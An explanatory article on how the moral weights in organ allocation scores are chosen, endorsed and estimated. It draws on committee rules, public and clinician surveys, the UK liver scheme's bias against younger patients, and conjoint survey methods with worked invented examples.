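# Setting and checking the moral weights in medical allocation algorithms

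## What an allocation score is and where its weights come from

An allocation rule is a procedure that ranks patients for a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Donated organs are always scarce, and hospitals face the same problem with ventilators when a pandemic fills their intensive care beds. About 100,000 people are on the United States transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, while surgeons there performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Leaving each choice to a doctor's judgement is hard at this scale. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a national list can hold thousands of candidates and that someone must decide quickly once an organ becomes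 available. They also see a benefit in written criteria, which people can debate openly.

When a deceased donor has a usable organ, an organ procurement organisation enters the organ's details into a national matching system, which produces a match run, a list of candidates ranked by priority. The organisation offers the organ to the first candidate's transplant team, which must quickly accept it or let the offer pass to the next candidate.

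Kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney is incompatible. Several such pairs trade donors so that each patient receives a kidney from another patient's donor. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, in which an algorithm searches the possible trades for the set with the highest total weight.

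### Attributes, rating scales and weights

A composite score reduces each patient to one number and ranks patients by it. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, sets out the structure for the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, which now ranks lung candidates this way. The designers first pick attributes: traits of the patient, or features of the match between patient and organ. A rating scale turns each attribute's raw value (days waited, say) into a number from 0 to 1. Each attribute also has a weight, the share of the total points that it can contribute. The score is then

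score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a rating, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 100.

An invented score shows the arithmetic. It has four attributes, and two patients, P and Q, are competing for the same organ.

| Attribute | Weight | P's rating | P's points | Q's rating | Q's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.9 | 27 |
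| Waiting time | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Being hard to match | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 54 | | 63 |

Q comes first by nine points, although P is sicker and has waited longer.

The weights also determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. A drop of 0.1 in expected benefit lowers a patient's score by 3 points, and a rise of 0.075 in urgency offsets it. Greater urgency cannot close every gap. If P deteriorated to the top of the urgency scale, P's score would rise by 8 points to 62, and P would still come second.

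Older rules often have no such exchange rates. Alcorn explains that they sort candidates into classes first and compare urgency only within a class, so even the most urgent patient in a lower class ranks behind everyone in a higher class.

The effect of a weight depends on the rating scale it multiplies. Suppose the rating for expected benefit rises in a straight line from 0 for no extra years of life to 1 for twenty, so that P's 0.4 stands for eight years and Q's 0.9 for eighteen. If the designers instead give the full rating to any gain of five years or more, both patients rate 1. P's total becomes 72 and Q's 66, so the organ goes to P, even though all four weights are the same as before.

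### Predictions and value judgements

A prediction of how long a patient will live with a particular organ is a factual claim. It may be very uncertain, but later survival data can show that it was wrong. Registry data cannot settle how much an extra year of life should count against a high risk of dying this month, because that is a value judgement.

Alcorn separates questions of data from questions of value using the example of patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Records of past transplants can show how far a patient's height, blood type or immune sensitivity reduces the chance of getting an organ, so the ratings for these traits can rest on data. But Alcorn calls it a "values laden" question how much being hard to match should count relative to urgency or survival. In the invented score, data could support Q's rating of 1 for being hard to match but could not justify the weight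 of 10.

In practice, the predictions also contain value judgements, including the choice of what to predict. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that most countries have ranked liver patients by MELD, a formula that predicts survival on the waiting list and so measures urgency. In 2018 the United Kingdom switched to a score that uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor to predict the net survival gain from a transplant. Ranking by either urgency or expected benefit could pass for a purely medical calculation, but the choice between them can change who comes first. P beats Q by 80 to 50 if all 100 points go to urgency, but loses by 90 to 40 if they all go to expected benefit.

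Some terms in the formulas are disputed. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, objects that the latest version of MELD adds 1.33 points for female patients without a biological justification. MELD's designers added the points for fairness, to correct a disadvantage that women faced under the earlier version. The review also criticises the use of race as a predictor in kidney scoring, and reports that removing it made no significant difference to how well the model predicted.

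### Four origins of a rule

**Committees.** Historically, experts wrote allocation policies as explicit rules (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*). Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in most working kidney exchanges as often opaque and ad hoc, with factors that include which hospital registered the patient-donor pair. Still, someone chose each weight and could in principle defend it.

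**Survey answers.** Researchers can instead show people pairs of patients, ask who should come first, and compute the weights that best fit the answers. Freedman and colleagues did this with paid online participants, and used the weights only to break ties between sets of trades that gave equally many transplants. In their simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the types of patient in the same order. Using the weights did significantly raise or lower the chances of patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Weights set this way are at least based on people's answers to questions about priority.

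In revealed preference analysis, the analyst looks for the weights that best reproduce past decisions. Alcorn reports that the American network planned to apply this method to years of match runs to obtain a points-based version of its existing policy as a baseline.

The weights depend on which records the analyst uses. A match run shows the order that the policy produced, so weights fitted to match runs reproduce the old policy, including any unintended side effects. Acceptance records show what hospitals did with the offers, which varies widely. ABC News quotes the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain on a large study that found roughly a 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient gets a transplant, partly because some surgeons have more experience with anatomically complex kidneys. Weights fitted to acceptances would rank patients lower because their surgeons were inexperienced.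 The American lung committee declined to score the likelihood of acceptance, in part because it did not want to "reinforce poor acceptance practices".

Suppose that, in the invented example, busy teams had for years passed over hard-to-match patients because the extra laboratory tests took too long. A rule fitted to those choices might give no weight to being hard to match. Q would then lose ten points and score 53, and P would get the organ with 54, even though nobody had decided that hard-to-match patients should lose their priority.

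**Optimisation.** The designer names a goal, and a computer finds the ranking or weights that serve it best. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) describes a simple case, a rule that gives each heart to the patient whose predicted survival it would increase most. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses optimisation to compute a full set of weights for a heart score. The researchers needed these weights as a comparison for their own method because the American network had not proposed any as of early 2026.

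The British liver scheme is the best-documented case of an optimised rule that went wrong. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For each patient, the scheme subtracts predicted survival without the liver from predicted survival with it. But Narayanan and colleagues explain that the predictions look only five years ahead because the developers had ready access to only five years of follow-up data.

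In a made-up example, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old would each live an average of 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. Without one, the younger patient would average three of those years and the older patient one. Each patient's score is the difference, which is 1.5 years for the younger patient and 3.5 for the older. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient might gain thirty years and the older one twelve, but the score counts only the first five years.

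About 85% of recipients survive five years, so the "with transplant" half of the calculation is around 4.5 years for nearly everyone. Because that half barely varies, it has little effect on the ranking, whatever its official weight, and the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

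The scheme's preference for older patients followed from a decision about data, not from any of its stated aims. A patient group had warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients gain.

The scheme also put patients with cancer at a disadvantage. It used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and these predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the first three years, and the scheme was revised in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues stress that the fault was not visible in either model's coefficients. Finding it required simulating a population of patients.

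They accept that the scheme saves more lives than the regional system it replaced, but suspect that the improvement comes from the move to a national list and a better measure of need. The age problem remained after the 2022 revision. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from a group of liver charities, cites the finding that some older patients too well to qualify for the list have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients in urgent need. The response welcomes a draft recommendation from an official review that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation was about to start.

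A learned rule is one whose weights or form came from fitting data or optimising a goal. Its implicit weights are the ones that best reproduce its rankings, whether or not anyone chose them. An auditor can look for these weights even when there is no formula, as when a hospital asks a language model to rank patients.

### What endorsement has to mean

Implicit weights become informative when compared with weights that stakeholders have endorsed. Stakeholders are those with a claim to be heard on the rule: patients, donors, families, clinicians and the public. The comparison is worthless if "endorsed" is used loosely, so an auditor has to know who accepted what, by which procedure, and in what form.

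Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that real use would require policy-makers, doctors and participants in kidney exchanges to take part in setting the weights. They are unsure what the right mix of these groups would be, since medical training does not seem to help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

Weights are endorsed when stakeholders have accepted them through a stated procedure. Answering the questions used to fit the weights is not enough, because someone may answer forty comparisons without seeing the numbers 40, 30, 20 and 10 or learning that these put Q ahead of P. Stakeholders must accept the rating scales too. A panel that agreed to "30 points for expected benefit" assuming a twenty-year scale has not agreed to use a five-year scale, which gives the organ to P.

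Official adoption of a set of weights is also a procedure, but it shows only that the adopting body agreed to them. The American lung committee told the public in advance that it would not be bound by the majority view in its survey, because the proposal had to comply with federal law. When the network later changed the lung weights by emergency action, a patients' letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the committee's unanimous advice appeared to have been overridden.

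Britain's official rule gave adults priority over children for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families pressed for change because children were waiting five times longer than adults, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). An auditor who had treated the old rule as the endorsed standard would have passed any algorithm that copied it.

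The form of the endorsement limits what an auditor can test. Suppose stakeholders agree only that urgency matters most, followed by expected benefit, waiting time and being hard to match. The weights 40, 30, 20 and 10 respect that order and favour Q. The weights 55, 25, 15 and 5 also respect it, but they favour P by 61.5 points to 59.5. The agreed order therefore doesn't determine which of the two should get the organ.

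People may also endorse results for the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or more equal access, without saying which patient traits should earn points. Zilberstein and colleagues favour asking about results, arguing that questions about individual patients confuse the means of allocation with its ends. An endorsement of results contains no patient weights to compare with a rule's implicit weights, so it has to be compared with the results the rule produces. When Zilberstein and colleagues made this comparison for American heart allocation, the current policy achieved 0.66 of the best result possible with hindsight, judged by the priorities their participants expressed. A policy optimised for those priorities achieved 0.95.

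## Deciding who is asked and which patient traits may count

The organisers of a survey choose whom to ask and which patient traits the questions mention. Both choices limit the weights that the survey can produce.

### Whose views

Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, treat donated organs as a community resource because the general public supplies them and any member of the public may one day need one. They also examine the practical argument that people will donate more readily if the allocation rule reflects their priorities. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Of the 48 respondents reluctant to donate a dead relative's organs, 18% (about nine people) said they would be more willing if the policy took their preferences into account.

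Patients know what waiting for an organ is like and live with the consequences of the rule, but they also have a personal stake in which rule is chosen. *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities* (2023) asked 285 German transplant patients and relatives to choose between described candidates. Patients who already had a transplant cared about how many years of life the organ would add, but this had no significant effect on the choices of patients still waiting. Respondents gave 55-year-old candidates about the same priority as 25-year-olds, but gave less priority to 40-year-olds. Nearly a third of respondents were in their fifties, and the study suggests that they may have seen themselves in the older candidate.

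Researchers rarely reach many of the donors and families who gave the organs. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) reports answers from 908 British patients but only 48 donors or donors' relatives.

Clinicians know what a transplant can achieve and can foresee effects of a rule that laypeople would miss, but they also have their own interests. *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* (Elalouf, 2022) cites research in which some kidney specialists felt they had to protect their centre's reputation by selecting "good" patients. Australian kidney specialists told interviewers that balancing benefit against equity was a job for policy-makers and the public.

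Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021), also in Australia, compared the public with professionals directly in *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*. They drew up 29 principles, showed a few at a time to 1,082 members of the public and 206 transplant professionals, and asked which was the most important and which the least. They converted each group's choices into scores from 0 for its least favourite principle to 100 for its favourite. The public's favourite was priority for the longest-waiting patients. Priority for the sickest scored 94 with the public and 44 with professionals. The professionals' favourite was giving the longest-lasting kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, which scored 75 with the public.

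Some of this gap may come from wording. The public gave a score of 89 to the plain statement that overall survival should be maximised, but it takes some specialist knowledge to see that matching kidneys to patients by life expectancy serves the same goal. The scores also show only the order and spacing within a group, so 94 against 44 doesn't mean the public feels twice as strongly.

Other studies don't show the same split, and Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, finds little evidence for a general difference between the public and professionals. Bunnik reviews German interviews in which patients favoured good outcomes after transplantation, and a British study in which the public preferred saving the most lives to treating the sickest first.

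### The Israeli surveys and the points system

Israel ranks kidney candidates by points and, unusually, gives extra points to patients who registered as organ donors at least three years before joining the waiting list. Elalouf and colleagues surveyed 604 Jewish adults by telephone about which criteria should count. Elalouf later put matching questions to 25 experts, mostly kidney specialists, who had sat on allocation committees. Prognosis was the most important criterion for 51% of the public sample and 52% of the experts. In both groups, waiting time came second and donor registration was most often chosen as least important.

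Both surveys also included the same six pairs of patients. The middle columns give the percentages choosing patient A, patient B and neither.

| Patient A | Patient B | Public: A / B / neither | Experts: A / B / neither | Points: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | Aged 45 | 20 / 5 / 71.5 | 8 / 8 / 84 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| 70% chance of success, waited 4 years | 90% chance of success, waited 1 year | 39 / 45 / 12 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 3.92 / 4.48 |
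| Registered donor, aged 40 | Not registered, aged 20 | 36 / 20 / 41 | 44 / 16 / 40 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| Registered donor, 70% chance of another kidney soon | Not registered, 30% chance of another kidney soon | 40 / 36 / 21 | 20 / 76 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Registered donor, waited 1 year | Not registered, waited 4 years | 23 / 53 / 21 | 24 / 76 / 0 | 2.48 / 1.92 |
| Registered donor, 70% chance of success | Not registered, 90% chance of success | 27 / 51 / 19 | 32 / 48 / 20 | 4 / 4 |

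Elalouf and colleagues conclude that the public's preferences are generally compatible with the points system, but the six pairs don't support this very well. Three are ties on points, which the researchers had not noticed when they wrote them. In the age pair, most people had no preference, though most of those who did chose the patient with more points. In the second pair, more people chose the patient with more points, but the margin was not statistically significant. The waiting-time pair is the only one where one patient has more points and a majority of the public chose a patient, and both the public and the experts chose the patient with fewer points.

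The 60–40 split among the 25 experts in the second pair was 15 people against 10, which could easily be chance. When the experts were asked what the public would consider most important, 13 guessed waiting time and only two guessed prognosis, which was the top choice of both the public and the experts themselves. Asking clinicians what the public wants is therefore a poor substitute for asking the public.

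### Who ends up in the sample

In the Israeli public survey, 42% of the households approached took part. Of those who answered, 37% held a donor card, compared with 14% of adults nationally. This difference probably had little effect on the results for the question about donor registration, because card-holders and others gave nearly the same answer. Comparing subgroups in this way is an easy check, but it cannot recover the views of people who were never approached, and the survey left out Arab citizens, about a fifth of the population.

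Open invitations produce larger distortions. While designing a new kidney score, the American transplant network let anyone compare the candidate attributes online. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports that 431 people took part, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% were "general public/other". Larkin warns that the overall ratings lean towards the hospital professionals and that the exercise is not a public opinion survey.

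Larkin also gives a version in which each of the six groups counts equally. This stops the hospital staff from dominating, but the public group had only a handful of members, so each of them counts roughly 65 times as much as each hospital professional, and one unusual respondent could move the result. Equal weighting also assumes that the six groups deserve an equal say, and four of them consist of professionals.

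Even a large sample can hide a minority's views. In the study by Clark and colleagues, white British and other non-minority patients clearly favoured candidates with a better tissue match, but the 98 ethnic minority patients, out of 908 patients in total, did not. If the majority's answers implied 20 points for tissue match and the minority's implied none, pooling all the patients would give about 18 points and hide the disagreement. A sample of 98 may also be too small to detect a real preference, so the right response is to recruit more minority patients before setting the weight.

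Quotas help with the characteristics the organisers think of. Sypek and colleagues set quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and state, but very few of their respondents had kidney failure. The researchers call for separate studies of patients.

### Finding the traits

Open-ended elicitation means asking people what should matter before showing them a list. Researchers do this through interviews, free-text questions or focus groups, where a facilitator leads a small discussion.

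For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2020), Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues interviewed 31 people in six focus groups at Hannover Medical School. They excluded transplant patients and professionals because they expected their interests to differ from the public's. In sessions of about two hours, participants discussed transplantation in general, then which criteria should count. Finally, each participant placed five stickers on the criteria they thought most important.

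All six groups treated medical compatibility as a precondition. They wanted organs to go to urgent patients and to those who would benefit most, with waiting time as an additional criterion. Every group raised the idea of favouring people who had been willing to donate, though some participants pointed out that children and people with dementia could not have registered as donors. The groups rejected sex and financial status outright. Some groups discussed family responsibilities, but participants found them too hard to judge. Many accepted age as a sign of how long a transplant would help, and some wanted to put children first because they had lived the least. Participants disagreed about whether lifestyle should count.

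No group settled on a final rule. When the facilitators described pairs of patients, participants asked for more information, switched to criteria they had earlier dismissed, or declined to decide. Some participants with no experience of transplantation suggested a lottery. Oedingen and colleagues attribute this to an understandable wish to avoid hard choices, and recommend a choice survey to find the weights.

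Focus groups are better for identifying traits that might count than for deciding how much weight each should get. The Hannover groups all brought up willingness to donate. But Israelis most often named it the least important criterion, and priority for registered donors scored 50 or less with both Australian groups.

The law bars allocation rules from using some traits, whatever respondents think of them. The American kidney committee chose its attributes before the public exercise, to fit the National Organ Transplant Act and the federal regulation known as the Final Rule. Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*, report that Norwegian law bases priorities in specialist care on severity, benefit and cost-effectiveness. Two Norwegian government committees considered adding responsibility for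 one's illness and rejected it. Official guidance in the English health service forbids unjustified advantage or disadvantage because of lifestyle. Israel's law, by contrast, requires the use of a contested trait, donor registration. Using a trait may be unfair even where the law allows it.

Banned traits can be filtered out before or after the survey. Filtering first avoids asking people about traits that nobody may act on. Filtering afterwards lets researchers see how strongly respondents feel about a banned trait, which helps them judge whether the same feeling has affected answers about permitted traits.

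### How the list fixes the answer

A trait left out of the survey questions gets a weight of zero. If a survey for the invented score left out being hard to match, the other three weights would grow to about 44, 33 and 22 to keep the total the same. P would then beat Q by 60 points to 59, even though no respondent had said that being hard to match should count for nothing.

In the German patient survey, the researchers deliberately left out urgency. Earlier studies had found that people would give organs even to very urgent patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, because they did not want anyone to die. The researchers instead used waiting time (three weeks, three months or three years) as an indirect sign of urgency, and it had no significant effect. This result does not show that these patients don't care about urgency, because nobody asked them about it directly.

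Omitting a trait from the survey can also inflate the weight of a trait that respondents use as a proxy for it. Suppose respondents care only about years of life gained, but the survey shows only ages. They choose younger patients because they assume those patients will gain more years, and their choices produce a weight for youth. If the designer adds this weight to a score that already includes expected benefit, the score counts the same years twice.

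Survey findings also depend on the range tested for each patient trait. The Israeli public survey compared patients aged 20 to 45, so its finding that age mattered little can't be extended to a choice between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

A proxy is a permitted trait that carries information about a banned one. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives the example of hepatitis C status, which the British liver score uses. The infection can itself affect how well a transplant works, but it is also more common among people who inject drugs or drink. A score that includes neither behaviour can therefore still rank these patients lower. In the invented score, suppose a proxy cut Q's rating for expected benefit from 0.9 to 0.5. Q's total would fall by 12 points to 51, and the organ would go to the other patient, who has 54. The paper suggests leaving out predictors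 that are closely correlated with ethnic group, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat, and monitoring how different groups fare.

### Responsibility for illness

Drinking is the hardest trait to decide on, because it can count against a patient for two reasons. One is fault, on the view that a patient who helped to cause the illness has a weaker claim. The other is prognosis, because the patient may drink again and damage a transplanted liver.

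Everett and colleagues surveyed 428 British and 1,141 Norwegian doctors. In Britain, 44% agreed that access to scarce organs should depend on patients' responsibility for their disease, and 34% disagreed. In Norway, 52% agreed and 27% disagreed. The Norwegian figures are more reliable because the response rate was 75% there and only 6% in Britain. They are also more surprising, because Norway had officially rejected the idea.

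The doctors also had to choose between two liver patients in their forties who had waited equally long. One had alcoholic cirrhosis and had been sober for a year, and the other had a liver disease unrelated to drinking. Among the Norwegians, 50% chose the patient whose disease was unrelated to drinking and 1% chose the patient with alcoholic cirrhosis. The British figures were 37% and 4%. The rest would have tossed a coin or did not know. The description gave no prognosis for either patient, so some doctors may have been thinking about the risk of relapse rather than fault.

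An experiment in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* separates the two reasons better. Its 172 British participants read about a patient whose new liver would be twice as likely to fail as another patient's. Half were told that the cause was the patient's immune system, and the other half that the patient was predicted not to take their medication. In the first group, 92% found it acceptable to give this patient lower priority, compared with 70% in the second.

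The second figure is lower than we would expect if people mainly wanted to punish bad behaviour. Most seem to have cared about the outcome and been somewhat reluctant to hold predicted behaviour against someone. But the scenario said the prediction came from a genetic test, which may have made the patient seem less to blame. In the same survey, 77% wanted to favour patients likely to drink less in future, but only 25% wanted to favour those less likely to commit crimes.

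*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that far fewer patients lose a new liver to drinking than doctors once feared, and that the public has become more supportive of patients with alcohol-related liver disease. According to *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation*, the once-common requirement of six months' abstinence before listing never had much scientific support. In an American study of 147 patients who received early transplants, 94% were alive after a year. These patients were carefully selected, and a return to drinking still predicts death after a transplant. That may justify assessing each patient's risk of relapse, but it does not justify lowering the priority of everyone with alcohol-related liver disease.

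The argument from fault doesn't depend on these figures. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* sets out the case that people with alcoholism still had choices, and that when organs are this scarce it is fair to put them behind patients who did nothing to cause their illness. Critics answer that nobody can measure how responsible a particular patient is. *Social justice for adults with high body weight* reviews this objection and two others: that such policies fall hardest on minorities and the poor, and that they would be fair only if they covered every self-caused illness. The last objection is a problem for any score that penalises only drinking.

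### Can popular preference justify a weight?

Bunnik argues that even if a good sample of the public wanted drinkers to rank lower, that would not make it right, because what people prefer does not determine what they ought to do. Bunnik sees addiction as a treatable illness largely outside the patient's control, and holds that ranking people by fault is incompatible with their equal moral worth.

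Preferences may also come from prejudice. When Sypek and colleagues invited comments, some members of the public wanted people with criminal records or tattoos to get lower priority or none. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease* describes an argument that the image of the drunk driver distorts public views of alcoholism, although many alcoholics never drive drunk.

One reply is to filter out impermissible traits. For Bunnik, any rule must treat patients equally regardless of sex, ethnicity or social position. Filtering works well for tattoos, which can be left off the list, but it doesn't stop permitted traits from acting as proxies for excluded ones, or prejudice from raising the weight of a permitted trait. The German patients cared most about whether a candidate would follow medical instructions. That is a legitimate medical concern, but they also saw people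 who lose organs by not following instructions as "undeserving", so some of the weight may reflect blame. Someone also has to decide what to filter out, and people who disagree about fault will disagree about whether to exclude it.

Another reply is to ask people for their reasons and discount answers that rest on bad ones. Some Hannover participants wanted drinkers and smokers to rank lower because they would do worse after a transplant. Oedingen and colleagues note that survival rates are now very similar, so this reason no longer supports a penalty. The method is good at exposing factual mistakes but much less effective when people give a respectable reason for a judgement they reached on other grounds. Oedingen and colleagues suspect that some participants talked about prognosis to avoid the awkward question of fault. Asking for reasons also takes time, so it is practical in citizens'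 panels but not in a ten-minute online survey.

Critics charge that a majority could vote a prejudice into the rule. The reply that concedes most to them is that public views are only one input. Sypek and colleagues say that public opinion "should not dictate health policy" and that surveys do not replace ethical criticism. This answers the charge, but it does not follow that experts should decide alone. Bunnik hopes that transplant professionals need not share the public's punitive views, but around half of the Norwegian doctors wanted organ access to depend on responsibility.

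The case for using public preferences is strongest where several answers are morally defensible, as with the balance between urgency and benefit. Bunnik accepts both as legitimate aims and finds no agreed way to rank them, so giving urgency a weight of 40 doesn't wrong anyone in the way that a penalty for tattoos would. Even there, survey responses can have no influence if they are treated as just one input. The American kidney committee planned to consider its survey results alongside its own priorities and the law. Unless a committee states in advance which weights it will take from respondents, and explains any departure, outsiders can't tell whether the survey changed anything.

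## Conjoint surveys: estimating weights from choices between described patients

In a conjoint survey, also called a discrete choice experiment, people see pairs of described patients and choose which one should get an organ. Researchers vary the patients' attributes and use thousands of answers to estimate how much each attribute influenced the choices. The method's main attraction is that respondents make the same kind of choice that an allocation rule makes, without having to name a weight.

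### Attributes and levels

Researchers take the traits that focus groups or experts have suggested and give each one a few levels, such as waits of one month, two years and ten years. They then run a pilot to see which ones work. When Clark and colleagues piloted their British kidney survey on 60 people, some objected that ranking patients by employment discriminated against those who were retired or too ill to work, and most agreed that it should go, so the researchers dropped it. Life expectancy produced implausible patients, so they replaced it with a list of diseases that shorten life. One question had paired a 70-year-old who had severe arthritis and 12 years to live with a 45-year-old who had no other illness but would die sooner.

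The researchers made some of these decisions themselves. The pilot group ranked self-inflicted illness and following medical advice highly, but the researchers left both out after doctors told them that alcohol and drugs rarely cause kidney failure and that patients unlikely to follow advice would not receive transplants anyway. The final survey therefore did not measure how much weight respondents gave to blame.

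### Building the questions

If someone gives the organ to Q in the invented example, Q's advantages in expected benefit and being hard to match must have outweighed P's advantages in urgency and waiting time, but we can't tell from this one answer which of Q's advantages mattered. To separate them, other questions have to combine the attributes differently. The six attributes in *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities*, the survey of German patients and relatives, make 648 different patients and over 200,000 pairs. That is too many to ask about, so the researchers used 24 pairs and gave each respondent eight.

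In an orthogonal design, the attributes are uncorrelated across the questions, so long waits appear as often with young patients as with old ones. Clark and colleagues used an orthogonal design of 18 questions, split into two sets of nine. It was also a main-effects design, which assumes that each attribute adds the same amount whatever the levels of the others. If that assumption is false, the joint effect of two attributes gets mixed into the estimates of their individual effects, and later analysis generally can't separate them.

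An efficient design does not require zero correlation between attributes. It uses the questions expected to give the most information about the coefficients. In the logit model described below, the information that one question gives about an attribute's coefficient is p(1 − p)d², where p is the predicted chance of choosing the first patient and d is the difference between the patients' ratings on that attribute. A question that splits people evenly has a p(1 − p) of 0.25. One that 95% would answer the same way has about 0.05, so it gives only a fifth as much information for the same d. Predicting p requires some idea of the coefficients before the survey has measured them. *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs* (Howard, Jan and colleagues, 2011) describes the Australian PAraDOx programme's plan to pilot the survey on 100 people and use their answers to shape the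 final questions.

The German researchers chose their sample size with a rule of thumb that the number of respondents, times the number of questions, times the number of patients per question, divided by the largest number of levels of any attribute, should be at least 1,000. With eight questions, two patients in each and four levels of age, they needed 250 people. The same calculation for the British kidney survey gives about 5,400 for the 908 patients but only 288 for the 48 donors and donors' relatives. As one would expect from so small a sample, most of the donors' estimates were too imprecise to use.

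### Writing the choice tasks and checking attention

Respondents in both surveys had to choose one of the two patients. Clark and colleagues required a choice because many people in the pilot felt uncomfortable deciding, and a "cannot decide" box would have let them avoid choosing even when they had a preference.

Forcing people to choose can change the result a lot. When Elalouf and colleagues asked the Israeli public about age, most people had no preference. Excluding them gives 80% support for the younger patient. If they had been forced to choose and had split evenly, support would have been about 58%. For a rule that has to rank everyone, 58% is probably the better guide to how strongly the public feels. But forced choices can't show whether the public doesn't care about a difference or is evenly divided over it.

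Researchers often add a question in which one patient is plainly the better choice, to catch people who aren't reading. The German survey excluded nine people who got this question wrong. Someone answering at random has an even chance of passing, so about as many careless respondents probably stayed in. A second check question would halve the number who remain. The better choice has to be obvious on every reasonable moral view. If one patient is healthier and the other needs treatment more urgently, choosing the more urgent patient may reflect a considered opinion, and excluding people for it would bias the weights.

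### The logit model

The logit model gives each patient a value, V, which is a sum much like the composite score:

V = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + βₙrₙ

Each r is a rating, and each β is a coefficient that the survey has to estimate. The model then assumes that people choose the patient with the higher value, after some random noise has been added to each. The noise stands for everything the researchers did not measure, including lapses of attention and considerations missing from the description. If it follows a particular bell-like curve, the chance that a respondent chooses P over Q is

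Pr(P over Q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_P − V_Q))

When the two values are equal, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as P's lead grows.

Suppose that a survey for the invented score produced the coefficients 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Attribute | Coefficient | P's rating × coefficient | Q's rating × coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Expected benefit | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 30 |
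| Waiting time | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 20 |
| Being hard to match | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.16 | 2.52 | 100 |

Q's score is 0.36 higher than P's, so the chance that a respondent chooses P is 1 / (1 + e^0.36), or about 41%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the respondents' answers most probable.

Under a composite score with these weights, Q always gets the organ, although about four in ten respondents would have chosen P. Respondents in real surveys often disagree in this way. Clark and colleagues fitted a probit model, which is nearly the same but assumes normally distributed noise. It predicted 63% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

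### From coefficients to weights

The ratings in the invented score run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the most its attribute can add to V. Dividing each coefficient by their total, 4.0, and multiplying by 100 gives the weights 40, 30, 20 and 10.

Most surveys instead describe patients in years or percentages. The analyst then multiplies the coefficient by the range of levels tested before dividing by the total, as *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening* explains. Analysts already build scores this way. For example, *Establishment of a value assessment framework for orphan drugs in China* turns survey coefficients into weights for judging drugs for rare diseases.

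An exchange rate is the ratio of two coefficients. On the twenty-year scale for expected benefit, one extra year of life raises the rating by 0.05 and V by 0.06. If the waiting-time scale covers ten years, one year of waiting raises V by 0.08. An extra year of life therefore offsets nine fewer months on the waiting list.

Clark and colleagues published exchange rates like these, expressed in years of waiting, but did not publish weights. The weights below come from multiplying their coefficients by the ranges tested.

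| Attribute | Range tested | Years of waiting it offsets (patients / professionals) | Weight (patients / professionals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 month to 10 years | | 21 / 13 |
| Kidney survival at one year, from tissue match | 86% to 90% | 1.4 / 1.3 per percentage point | 12 / 7 |
| Dependants | none to 4 | 1.4 / 1.6 for each | 12 / 8 |
| Age | 65 to 20 | 0.16 / 0.48 per year younger | 15 / 29 |
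| Diseases that shorten life | severe, moderate or none | 15.3 / 19.4 for moderate over severe | 32 / 31 |
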